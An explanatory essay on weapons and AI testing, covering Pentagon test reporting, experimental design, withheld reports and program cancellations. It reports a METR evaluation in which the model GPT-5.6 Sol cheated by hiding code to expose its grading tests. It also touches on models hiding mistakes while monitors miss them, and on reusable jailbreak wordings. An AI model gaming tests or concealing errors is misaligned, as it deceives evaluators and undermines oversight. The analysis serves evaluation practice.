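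METR faced a similar choice when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, judged by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it hid code in its early submissions to expose the tests that would grade it. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating it detected:

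| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. With so little data left, the upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

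None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. The best choice also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to use the model for programming should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about hacking should note that finding a hidden answer also takes skill.

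METR handled this better than the Army did because it had a standard rule and published all three results. The standard rule makes 11.3 hours the best figure for comparison with earlier models, though METR noted that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. No rule can correct for cheating that METR missed, which counted as success in all three estimates.

### Once, or every time

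Evaluators must also decide how often a model has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try and 100 percent when one success in several attempts was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86 percent, with individual scores from about 81 to 92 percent.

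This does not mean that the best models fail one easy task in seven, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five slightly older models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. It therefore contains more awkward questions than everyday use does. Also, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a company that uses a model only to sort written complaints might see far fewer errors. But there is still a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time, and a developer that reports only single tries leaves it out.

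The right standard depends on whether a failed attempt can be repeated. If an agent must complete 20 steps without a mistake and gets each one right 97 percent of the time, it will finish only about 54 percent of its jobs, assuming the errors are independent. Consistency matters most for this kind of work. For misuse, one success may be enough. If a model gives dangerous instructions on 1 percent of attempts, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting them. A safety test that accurately reports a 99 percent refusal rate on single tries could therefore make the model seem safer than it is.

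### Choosing the conditions

A radio might work on flat ground and fail in the hills, or fail only when someone jams it. With two kinds of ground, two kinds of weather, jamming on or off, and a fresh or tired crew, there are 16 combinations, and the Army may be able to afford eight trials. Experimental design, a branch of statistics, offers ways to choose them:

| Trial | Ground | Jamming | Weather | Crew |
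|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flat | Off | Dry | Fresh |
| 2 | Hilly | Off | Dry | Tired |
| 3 | Flat | On | Dry | Tired |
| 4 | Hilly | On | Dry | Fresh |
| 5 | Flat | Off | Wet | Tired |
| 6 | Hilly | Off | Wet | Fresh |
| 7 | Flat | On | Wet | Fresh |
| 8 | Hilly | On | Wet | Tired |

Each condition appears in four of the eight trials, and the other conditions are balanced between those four and the other four. The Army can compare the four trials in hills with the four on flat ground, then use the same eight trials to compare jamming, weather and crews. Changing one condition at a time would take 20 trials to make the same comparisons, four under standard conditions and four for each change.

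This plan, called a fractional factorial design, cannot separate some combined effects. The results will look the same whether hills make jamming worse or rain makes tiredness worse. Testers would need more trials, or knowledge of how radios work, to tell which is happening.

In 1998 the National Research Council found that some Pentagon tests used such methods well, but that many designs were outdated and planning was not methodical. It recommended running more trials where results vary most, and some near the limits of normal use. For the Longbow Apache, the Army planned 320 firing opportunities at night and 256 by day. The council thought the difference between the new and old helicopters probably varied much more at night, so the night trials deserved a larger share.

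It also warned about the order of trials. If soldiers always use the old radio in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the new one benefits from what they learned in the morning. Testers can avoid this by choosing the order at random or by using each radio first equally often.

Statistical models can get more information from a small test. In one of the National Research Council's examples, testers fire a missile at four distances, once with smoke and once without at each distance. Taken separately, each of the eight results comes from a single shot. If analysts can assume that smoke adds the same error at every distance, they can use all eight shots for each estimate, which reduces its variance, a measure of uncertainty, by more than a third. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate will be precise but misleading.

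Another way to save trials is to check the results in stages and stop once they are clear, under rules written beforehand. Such tests are smaller on average, but they are hard to run when soldiers and test ranges have to be booked months ahead. They are easier for AI evaluators, who can usually start another batch when they need one.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, later adopted much of this thinking. Its *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016) presents experimental design as a way to cover the conditions in which troops will use a weapon and to decide how much testing is enough.

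The methods also suit language models. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) lists dozens of conditions to vary when a model answers questions from a collection of documents. Testers can ask the same question with and without a typing error, or include a false claim the model should correct. They can ask about something the documents do not cover, to see whether the model responds that the answer is missing or makes one up. They can also reply "Are you sure?" to see whether the model changes a correct answer.

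O'Brien compares standard AI benchmarks to developmental tests, which seems right, because a fixed set of questions rarely includes the users and documents a system will encounter at work. The article is a survey and does not test whether its designs predict performance in use. O'Brien acknowledges that the number of conditions soon becomes unmanageable, so testers have to choose which ones to include. That choice should start with how people will use the system and what would do the most harm.

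### Opponents do not choose at random

All this arithmetic depends on the trials resembling a random sample of the conditions the system will meet, but an enemy chooses the conditions. The National Research Council gives the example of a missile that hits every time in three scenarios and only 20 percent of the time in a fourth. If the four are equally common, the average is 80 percent, which might meet the requirement. An enemy who learns about the fourth scenario will try to fight in it every time, and the hit rate will be closer to 20 percent. The pilots playing the Soviet side did much the same when they hovered beyond the Sergeant York's range.

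The same applies to a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons. If it stops 30,000 harmful requests in a row, the formula gives 95 percent confidence that it lets through fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of that kind. But an attacker who finds one wording that works can reuse it and share it. That wording could succeed close to 100 percent of the time, and testing another 30,000 requests of the original kind would not reveal the problem.

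Designed experiments can make sure that testers try every known type of attack, in several languages and at different lengths. Unknown attacks call for a search, in which skilled people try one approach, study the response and change their method. It is then useful to know how many people searched, for how long and with what tools, and how many ways past the classifier they found. If five experts find none in two weeks, that gives an idea of how much effort a real attacker might need, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

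## Who hears the result, and in what words

The people who decide whether to buy a weapon rarely watch its tests. They read a summary of a longer report. Suppose the Army's new field radio passes 14 of 20 trials, and all six failures happen in the rain. The testers write that the radio is unreliable when wet. Their headquarters reports a 70 percent success rate with some problems in wet weather, and the program office adds that it has identified a fix. Congress then reads in the budget request that the radio performed well in dry conditions and that improvements are under way. All of these statements are true, but only the testers' wording would make anyone hesitate to fund the radio.

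### The Congressional Data Sheets

From 1973, the Pentagon sent its operational test results each year to the congressional committees that decided weapons funding, in short summaries called Congressional Data Sheets. GAO's 1985 review of concurrent programs also examined the sheets that Congress had received in early 1984 for eight weapons. The sheets for all eight left out or misdescribed test results or related information that GAO thought Congress needed.

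The sheet on the Sergeant York covered a test of the gun's reliability and durability. The Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive the gun 4,000 miles. It ran short of time and fired only about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it traveled less than 300 miles. The Army told Congress only that it had completed fewer test events than planned. It didn't say how large the shortfall was, or that the original plan was the minimum needed to settle critical questions about the gun.

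The wording also hid the most useful finding. Although testers learn little about a weapon when bad weather cuts a reliability test short, a test that falls short because the weapon keeps breaking down is strong evidence that the weapon is unreliable.

The Army admitted in the sheet that reliability had declined during the test, and blamed heavy wear and a lack of spare parts. But it left out other bad news. The gun had built-in equipment that was supposed to show the crew which part had failed, so that the Army would need fewer mechanics and spares. The Army mentioned that the test would cover this equipment, but not that the testers had found it inadequate. It also omitted every safety fault the testers had reported. Twice they had found a bent arm on a safety switch, and with the switch out of action, the turret could crush anyone caught between it and the chassis. The Army's instructions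 for writing the sheets did not specifically ask for safety faults.

The Air Force's sheet on the air-launched cruise missile called some flights a "partial success" even though the missile had crashed. The project office counted a flight as a partial success if it met any one of its many objectives, such as a clean launch. The Strategic Air Command, which would have to use the missile in a war, counted the same flights as failures. The project office's definition is reasonable for engineers, who can learn a lot from a missile that flies for an hour before it crashes. But Congress was deciding whether to pay for missiles that reach their targets, and the sheet did not make clear that the missiles on these flights had crashed.

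The Air Force also left out that crews needed a lot of extra labor to work around the missile's software problems. Officials told GAO that they omitted this because they expected to solve the problem. GAO thought they should have reported it and updated the sheet once they fixed it. That would have taken little effort, and Congress could have checked a year later whether the fix had worked.

### Where the words changed

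Senior officials may have softened what testers wrote in the Army's evaluation of the Sergeant York in 1985, which became more favorable as it moved up the chain of command. But GAO followed the Data Sheets through each service and found that in the Navy and the Air Force, most of the problems it identified were already in the first drafts, which the independent test agencies wrote themselves. Several layers of review left those problems unchanged.

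The Navy's testers assessed the Aegis air-defense system for cruisers in several kinds of environment, but the sheet sent to Congress included only the results from the less severe ones. It also included the testers' conclusion that the system was potentially effective, but left out their conclusion that known problems remained unresolved.

GAO partly blamed the services' instructions, which repeated the Pentagon's general guidance without explaining what a useful summary should contain. The testers may also have softened their language because they knew the sheets would accompany a request for money, though GAO did not show this. In either case, someone has to specify what the summary must include, because a tester's independence does not guarantee a frank summary.

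The Army had a more obvious problem because the office that wanted the weapon also summarized the evidence against it. The headquarters office for research, development and acquisition was responsible for the test section of each sheet, and the program manager, the test agency and the Secretary of Defense's staff could comment on it.

Several Army organizations also tested each weapon and reported separately. According to Connor, nobody was responsible for working out what their results meant together. Suppose one laboratory finds that the field radio's battery lasts 22 hours instead of the required 24. Another finds that cold weather shortens battery life by 20 percent, and a third finds that jamming shortens it by 25 percent because the radio has to repeat messages. None of these results looks like a reason to cancel the radio. But if the effects multiply, a company under jamming on a cold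 day gets about 13 hours from each battery, and that figure appears in none of the three reports. After GAO criticized this arrangement in February 1984, the Army began a trial in which its operational test agency combined the various results into one evaluation.

### A report straight from the testers

The Defense Department agreed that the Data Sheets were inaccurate and incomplete and promised that the new test office would make sure they improved. Congress had reason to want more than a promise. GAO had first complained about the sheets in 1979 and praised the department a year later for reporting test conclusions well, but by 1984 that improvement had disappeared.

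The 1983 law that created the test office required its director to report on each major weapon before full-rate production and to report annually on all the Pentagon's operational testing. Both reports come from someone who does not work for the service that wants the weapon, so the law did not rely on the services to write better summaries.

In a draft of its 1985 review, GAO proposed that the director justify to Congress any decision to start production without enough test results. The department objected that its decision-makers, not the testers, must judge whether a risk is acceptable. GAO accepted this and asked only for the director's views on the missing tests. GAO was right to change its proposal, because a tester who has to defend a production decision becomes partly responsible for it and may find it harder to criticize the weapon later.

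An entry in the annual report typically covers the weapon's purpose, the testing done and whether it was adequate, then the weapon's effectiveness, suitability and ability to survive an attack, and ends with recommendations. The entry on the Army's IVAS headset shows how this differs from a Data Sheet. In it, the testing office reports the infantry company's poorer results with the headset and the soldiers' physical symptoms, and explains why it could not formally rule on effectiveness. Leaving these out, a program office could truthfully have written that soldiers completed two 72-hour missions with IVAS and provided valuable feedback.

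Requiring the reports by law does not ensure that the director writes them bluntly, and some people who want tougher testing criticize them. Winslow Wheeler, who worked for GAO and for both parties in the Senate, argues in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that earlier directors made it possible to tell good weapons from bad ones, and that recent reports mostly do not.

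### The 2026 removal

On July 30, 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the change, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays Bloomberg's account. To read the reports, people now need a Common Access Card, an identity card the department gives to military personnel and some officials and contractors after a background check.

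On August 17, the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that many of the files were still on the department's website after the removal, available to anyone who knew the address. POGO collected the reports and posted links to them.

On August 12 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both members of armed services committees, wrote to Secretary Hegseth to object. In their letter, published by Warren's office, they quote the law on the director's reports. If a report is classified or carries other restrictions, the director must also give Congress a version that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". They argue that Congress always intended the public to see this version.

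That provision covers what the director sends to Congress, not what appears on a website, so the department could argue that the removal didn't violate it. POGO answers most of this objection by citing a second law, which requires the department to post on a public website the reports it must submit to Congress. Together, the two laws make a strong case that the removal was illegal, though no court has ruled on it.

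Warren and Norcross asked for answers by August 26. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), published on August 31, mentions no reply. The department did give journalists an explanation, telling Responsible Statecraft that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses. An official would not say whether future annual reports would be public.

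The department's argument is stronger than its critics acknowledge. Suppose an enemy reads in one report that a ship's radar loses small targets in heavy rain, in another that the ship's decoys are late, and in a budget document when the radar will next be upgraded. None of these facts is secret, but together they show how to attack the ship and how long the opportunity will last. An analyst might have taken months to connect such facts across thousands of pages, but an AI model can do it in an afternoon. GAO has accepted similar reasoning about the digital traces that troops and equipment leave online, which can threaten operations once someone combines them. Faults also take years to fix, and an enemy who learns about one can choose to fight where that fault matters most.

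This reasoning works much better for future reports than for old ones. Foreign governments had 25 years to download the old reports, so hiding the links mainly inconveniences journalists and voters. For future reports, the department could put the details that would help an attacker in a classified version and publish the verdict. The public needs to know that the radar is unsuitable, but not how much rain makes it fail. Congress chose this arrangement when it required an unclassified version. If officials believe AI has made even the verdicts dangerous, they should ask Congress to change the law.

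The office has restricted access to its findings before. It took the reports off its website after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though it gave journalists paper copies. Tom Christie, its director at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie favored putting the reports back because they helped hold programs to account. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the annual report the office published in January 2022 omitted performance data on more than 20 programs, including the Navy's newest aircraft carriers. According to Responsible Statecraft, the office gave up that kind of restriction after a public backlash.

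The latest removal may do more damage because the public is losing other sources too. In July 2026 the department blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35, saying it contained controlled information. GAO's audits and the test office's reports had been the main public sources on how well major weapons perform, and the test office has also lost most of its staff.

### Reports on AI models

AI developers publish far more about their tests than the Pentagon put in a Data Sheet. Some of it is unflattering. Anthropic included Apollo Research's admission that it could learn little about the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. But the developer still writes the system card and decides which results to emphasize. Outside evaluators and government agencies produce findings of their own, under different rules:

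| Report | Author | Audience | Who can remove material | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test office's report on a weapon | Director, outside the service buying it | Secretary and Congress | Nobody, in the version for Congress | Before full-rate production |
| System card | Developer | Public | Developer | Usually on the day of release |
| Outside evaluator's report | Evaluator | Public, and the developer first | Developer, within the terms of a contract | Varies; often at or after release |
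| Government findings on a model | Government agency | Officials and the developer; the public if the agency publishes | Agency | No fixed date for publication |

The most important difference is timing. Congress gets the director's report while it can still question the production decision. Readers usually get the system card after the developer has decided to release the model, too late to influence the release. The card can still help customers decide whether to use the model, and it may embarrass the developer into testing better next time.

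What a developer discloses also depends on the audience. Anthropic made two statements about its threshold for faster AI progress, one in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and one to investors. Both could be true, but someone who read only the card would have missed the more worrying one. A developer could avoid this by putting its overall judgment in the card and updating the card whenever that judgment changes.

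A long system card can have the same problem as the Army's piecemeal reports. One chapter of a 200-page card might report that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, another that it can work alone for days, and a third that the software monitoring it misses some bad behavior. Each finding may look tolerable on its own, but if all three are true, the model could do harm for days before anyone noticed, so someone has to assess them together. Anthropic does give an overall estimate of the risk from misaligned behavior, which is more useful than separate scores. The estimate would be more convincing if an outside evaluator wrote a page on the same question and Anthropic published it unchanged.

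Government findings are the hardest for outsiders to follow. In May 2026, details of security tests involving Microsoft, Google and xAI disappeared from a US government website (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Reuters). Nobody explained why, and the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions.

### The unpublished White House framework

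The rules for some government tests are secret too. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would show the government powerful new models before releasing them. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The framework was supposed to help determine which models it covered and to set requirements for confidentiality and security.

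On August 3 an official confirmed to CBS News that the AI model evaluation framework was final but gave no details. The White House met companies the next day to discuss it. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the text and that only the companies that might take part would know the details.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It also wants to know which companies take part, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

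Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal letter of October 30 and the list of records that came with it. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and released none of them. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited laws protecting cybersecurity information and internal advice. Another 28 are mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The earliest dates from June 25, so the government was apparently approving early users more than a month before it finished the framework.

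There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A list of early users could reveal a company's customers to competitors and potential targets to hackers. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, even by accident, which would make the scores meaningless. But it is hard to believe that every paragraph of the seven-page framework is too sensitive to release.

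The Pentagon publishes the equivalent rules for weapons, including which weapons need an operational test, who approves the plan, and who must receive the report. The weaknesses the test finds can remain classified. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that the public did not know which AI models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could still share models with other governments. A company could therefore announce that its model had been through the government's review, and customers could not tell whether it had passed a demanding test or officials had merely looked at it.

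### How to read a test report

Four questions reveal most of the problems in this history. They apply equally well to a budget summary and a system card. The table answers them for the Sergeant York's Data Sheet and for METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model's cheating spoiled the main measurement:

| Question | Sergeant York Data Sheet | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers plan? | No explanation that 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles were the minimum needed | To estimate how long a software task the model could complete half the time |
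| What did they do? | "Less than planned", with no sign of how much less | Ran the tasks, and published three very different estimates based on how they treated cheating |
| What did the author leave out? | Safety faults, and the failure of the fault-finding equipment | Nothing that changed the conclusions, according to METR |
| Who approved the text? | Army headquarters, after comments from the program manager and others | OpenAI's communications and legal teams |

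A reader should look for numbers in the answers to the first two questions and distrust phrases such as "partial success" unless the author defines them. Omissions are harder to spot, but a reader can find some by listing the tests in the developer's previous report or published safety policy and checking whether any are missing from the new report.

METR's answer to the last question is a weakness, but METR disclosed it in the report, so readers could take it into account. GAO's auditors, by contrast, had to trace the Data Sheets through three military services to find out who wrote them.

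## What it takes to stop a program

A bad test result ends a program only if someone who controls the money decides to end it. The Pentagon's test office can report frankly, but it cannot veto production. GAO pointed out in 1997 that the office could not even keep an unproven weapon from reaching the full-rate production decision.

Eight weapons programs help show what it takes to stop one. Three ended after poor tests: the Aquila drone, the Remote Minehunting System and the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle. The A-12 bomber and three Army programs ended mainly because of cost, delay or a changed need. The V-22 Osprey went into full production despite fatal crashes and an unfavorable test report.

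### Stopped after poor tests

The Aquila was a small Army drone with a television camera, built to find targets behind enemy lines and direct artillery at them. Development began in 1979, and by 1987 the Army expected the program, including 376 aircraft, to cost $2 billion. The operational test ran at Fort Hood, Texas, from November 1986 to March 1987. GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) reports that on only 7 of 105 flights the drone launched on time, found its targets, directed fire at them and returned safely.

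The Army's targets were low. A drone that just met the target for each stage of the mission would have completed at most 24 percent of its missions. The flights also took place in good weather, and the results did not account for enemy air defenses. The Defense Department called GAO's criticism unduly harsh and blamed most of the problems on the troops' lack of knowledge. GAO agreed that training would help, but thought the launch failures and poor target detection came mainly from the system itself.

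The Army planned to demonstrate most of its fixes after the production decision. It intended to retest target detection before the decision, but with smaller search areas, no camouflaged targets, and the drone attached to a manned airplane. According to GAO, Congress deleted the program's money in 1988 without waiting for the result and directed that the Aquila be combined with other remotely piloted vehicles.

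The Remote Minehunting System took much longer to stop. It was an unmanned craft of about seven tons that ran mostly underwater and towed a sonar to look for mines, so that the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship could stay out of the minefield. The Navy started the program in 1993 and had spent $706 million on it by 2015, according to Navy Times' *McCain slams Remote Minehunting System as a failure* (2015). The craft had to run for 75 hours between failures serious enough to end a mission.

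In 2013 the Navy reported that the craft averaged 192.5 hours between failures. The test office calculated 31.3 hours from the same trials, even though it counted only the failures that the ship's crew could not fully repair. DOT&E's *FY15 Navy Programs* explains part of the gap. The Navy had counted time when sailors were analyzing data and the craft was out of the water, and it had missed several critical failures. In sea trials in 2015, the whole system had 17 mission failures in 265.7 hours, or one every 15.6 hours. Six times, the ship could not get a craft back on board, and another vessel had to tow it to port.

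That August the test office warned the Pentagon's acquisition chief that reliability had stopped improving nearly a decade earlier. John McCain and Jack Reed, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, quoted the warning in a letter to the Pentagon and the Navy. They also listed other minehunting equipment the Navy could consider, according to USNI News' *McCain, Reed Chide Navy Over Problems With LCS Mine Countermeasure Package* (2015). The Navy responded by ordering an independent review and canceled the program early in 2016. DOT&E's *FY16 Navy Programs* reports that the Navy concluded that tests run from shore had given it a false sense of the craft's maturity. USNI News' *Navy Will Not Buy More RMMVs, Will Pursue System of Systems Approach* (2016) describes the Navy's plan for a competition among several other unmanned vehicles.

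Defense Daily's *Lockheed's Remote Minehunting System Cancelled* reports that a senior official cited poor reliability as the reason for the cancellation. Test results ended the program this time, although similar results had not done so earlier. The test office had put the craft's reliability at 21.8 hours, based on tests completed by mid-2010. The 2015 finding had more effect because the trials took place on the ship itself, where the failures were hard to dismiss, and because two senators with influence over the Navy's budget raised the issue.

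The Marine Corps' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle was an armored troop carrier designed to leave its ship 25 miles offshore, skim across the sea and fight on land. In a 2006 trial it ran for an average of 4.5 hours between breakdowns, against a requirement the Marines had already lowered from 70 hours to 43.5. The vehicles completed 2 of 11 amphibious tests, 1 of 10 gunnery tests and none of the 3 land mobility tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marines' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle (EFV)* (2011).

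The Marines then relaxed the requirements, gave the contractor, General Dynamics, $143.5 million for a redesign, and decided to repeat the whole development phase. The new prototypes were still in testing, with no significant surprises, when Secretary of Defense Robert Gates recommended cancellation on January 6, 2011, on the advice of the Secretary of the Navy and the commandant of the Marine Corps.

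Gates said the program had cost more than $3 billion and would need another $12 billion, for a fleet that could put 4,000 troops ashore. The program would take nearly all the Marines' money for vehicles, and Gates thought cheaper equipment could handle the most plausible landings. The failed trial contributed indirectly to the cancellation, because the redesign added years and expense. If the vehicle had been cheap, the Marines would probably have kept fixing it. Instead, they started the program that became the Amphibious Combat Vehicle.

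### Stopped for cost, delay or a changed need

The A-12 was a stealth bomber for the Navy's aircraft carriers. In January 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won a $4.8 billion contract to develop it, with a first flight due in June 1990. It never flew, so flight tests played no part in its end. Cost analysts saw the trouble first, but their warnings mostly stopped below Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) draws on two official investigations to trace what happened to them:

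| Date | Warning | What officials did with it |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy analyst estimated that costs could exceed the contract's ceiling by up to $200 million | The program manager gave superiors a lower figure |
| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff put the program two years behind and $500 million over the ceiling | Shelved the forecast, because "no one agreed with us", an analyst recalled |
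| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst, estimated an overrun of $1 billion | John Betti, the acquisition chief, did not press it with Cheney |
| May 4, 1990 | The contractors told the program manager that they would very probably exceed the ceiling | An admiral told the manager not to take a one-page summary to a meeting with the Navy's acquisition chief |

On April 26, 1990, Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and stay within its contract. Five weeks later, the contractors told the Navy they could do neither and could not absorb the extra cost, according to GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger*.

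Briefers mentioned the $1 billion estimate at two meetings Cheney attended, so it was not completely hidden from him. But Betti treated it as doubtful because Christle had only just gained access to the secret program's data. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general concluded Betti had erred in accepting the contractors' general assurances. Betti resigned in December.

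Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, considers this unfair. Abba worked for Christle at the time and thought Betti had done more than any predecessor to make the Pentagon take costs seriously. Betti's doubts were also understandable, because the Navy and both companies disagreed with an analyst who had seen the data for only a few days. But Cheney was about to vouch for the aircraft to Congress. Betti could have told him plainly that two groups of experts had estimates about $1 billion apart, and assigned someone to find out which was right.

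In January 1991 the Secretary of the Navy asked for a bailout of the A-12 program. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney wanted to know how much it would cost, and nobody could tell him. The Navy then estimated that completing the contract would cost $7.5 billion, while the contractors estimated $5.4 billion, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material*. On January 7 the Navy canceled the contract on Cheney's orders. The program had by then cost about $3 billion, according to GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991).

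The next three programs belonged to the Army. *Failure is not an Option* (Bogan, Kellermann and Percy, 2017) lists them among eight programs that each cost more than $2 billion and never fielded a complete system.

Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld canceled the Crusader, a self-propelled howitzer, in May 2002, after the Army had spent $2.2 billion on it. He did so because he thought the gun was better suited to the Cold War than to future wars, not because it had failed a test. He wanted to put the remaining money into more precise artillery. The Army and several members of Congress objected.

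The Comanche, a stealth scout helicopter, had been in development since the 1980s when the Army's own leaders canceled it in February 2004, after spending $7.9 billion. Its estimated price had risen from $8 million to $53 million per aircraft, and Bogan and colleagues blame slow technical progress and changed military needs after September 11, 2001. The Army planned to spend the savings on other helicopters and drones.

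Future Combat Systems was a family of new vehicles, drones and sensors linked by a network, and it cost $18.1 billion before Gates canceled it in 2009. Its vehicles would have relied more on good information than on heavy armor for protection, which seemed unwise after years of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The program had also entered its main development phase without enough evidence that it would work. Its technology was less mature than required, and it had not had a preliminary design review.

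### The Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel it in 1989 because of its cost, but Congress kept paying for it. A prototype crashed in 1992 and killed seven people. In April 2000, during operational testing, another Osprey crashed in Arizona and killed all 19 Marines aboard.

That November the test office judged the Osprey effective but not suitable, mainly because it was unreliable and needed too much maintenance. Four more Marines died in a crash the next month. The Pentagon grounded the fleet, put off full-rate production and appointed a panel, which recommended fixing the aircraft instead of abandoning it. Congress then limited production to the lowest rate that would sustain the factory. The limit applied until the Secretary could certify, from operational tests, that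 the hydraulics and flight software were fixed.

Engineers redesigned the Osprey's hydraulic lines and changed its software. In 2005 testers found the new version both effective and suitable, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that September. GAO later put the cost of development alone at $12.7 billion, about three times the first estimate. The aircraft had loyal supporters in Congress, and the Marines badly wanted it because their troop helicopters dated from the Vietnam War.

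### Comparing the cases

The table lists factors that might explain why some programs end and others survive. It includes certification because Congress sometimes makes funding conditional on it. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a program whose cost rises far above plan can continue only if the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential and has no feasible alternative.

| Weapon | Damaging independent finding | Certification | Who decided | Substitute | Falling procurement budget | Weak political support |
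|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila | Yes | Not a factor | Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remote Minehunting System | Yes | Passed in 2010 | Navy | Yes, but unfinished | No | Yes |
| Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle | Yes | Passed in 2007 | Secretary of Defense | Yes | Yes | No |
| A-12 | Yes, on cost | Not a factor | Secretary of Defense | No | Yes | No |
| Crusader | Partly | Not a factor | Secretary of Defense | Yes | No | No |
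| Comanche | Partly | Not a factor | Army | Yes | No | Yes |
| Future Combat Systems | Yes | Not a factor | Secretary of Defense | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| V-22 (continued) | Yes | Required after the crashes | Pentagon and Congress | Disputed | No | No |

The most common feature of the cancellations was an available substitute. In six of the seven, officials could point to another way of doing the job. The exception was the A-12, which Cheney cancelled with nothing ready to replace the Navy's old A-6 bombers. In five cases, the decision came from someone outside the service that wanted the weapon, who could spend the money on other things. In the other two, the Navy ended the minehunting system itself and the Army ended the Comanche.

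An independent finding is not enough to stop a program, since the Osprey had one too and continued. Certification was also a weaker barrier than it sounds. The minehunting system lasted about six years after the Pentagon certified it, and the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle lasted about four. Certification probably works best when the law specifies what evidence the Secretary needs, as it did for the Osprey, and when the Secretary is prepared to refuse, as Weinberger was with the Sergeant York.

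These cases prove very little. Many of the entries are judgments made with hindsight, and "substitute" is especially hard to judge because officials who cancel a weapon nearly always name something that will do its job. With six possible explanations and so few programs, one of them is also quite likely to fit by chance. If each condition had an even chance of being present in each of the seven canceled programs, and none had any effect, at least one condition would still be present in six or more of the seven about a third of the time.

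A better study would follow every weapon that did badly in an operational test. The programs here were chosen for their famous outcomes, and only one survived. The F-35, which went into full production after years of critical reports, would be a second survivor.

### A count of 312 programs

*Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (McNicol, 2017) covers a much larger sample of 312 major programs that entered full development between fiscal 1965 and 2009. The Pentagon, Congress or the White House ended 58 of them (19 percent) before any complete weapons entered service.

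The timing of the cancellations depended heavily on the budget. Money for buying weapons fell from fiscal 1986 to 1994 and again from 2009 to 2013. Officials canceled 32 programs in those 14 years, or about 2.3 a year, compared with 26 in the other 38 years, or about 0.7 a year. McNicol estimated that if budgets made no difference, the probability of a cluster of cancellations as large as the first would be 0.003, and the probability of one as large as the second would be 0.04.

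Large cost overruns were more common among canceled programs than completed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 25 canceled programs with usable data, 10 (40 percent) had costs per unit at least 50 percent above plan, after adjusting for the number bought, compared with 43 of 156 completed programs (28 percent). The data for canceled programs probably miss some late increases, so the real difference may be larger.

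McNicol also tried to identify who started each of the 58 cancellations, and attributed 21 to the military services, 23 to the Secretary of Defense's office, 10 to Congress and 4 to the White House. The count for the Secretary's office includes cases with no clear evidence that someone else was responsible. The services may have cancelled some programs because they expected to lose them anyway. A service that cancels its own weapon has a better chance of deciding where the money goes, which may help explain the Army's decision on the Comanche.

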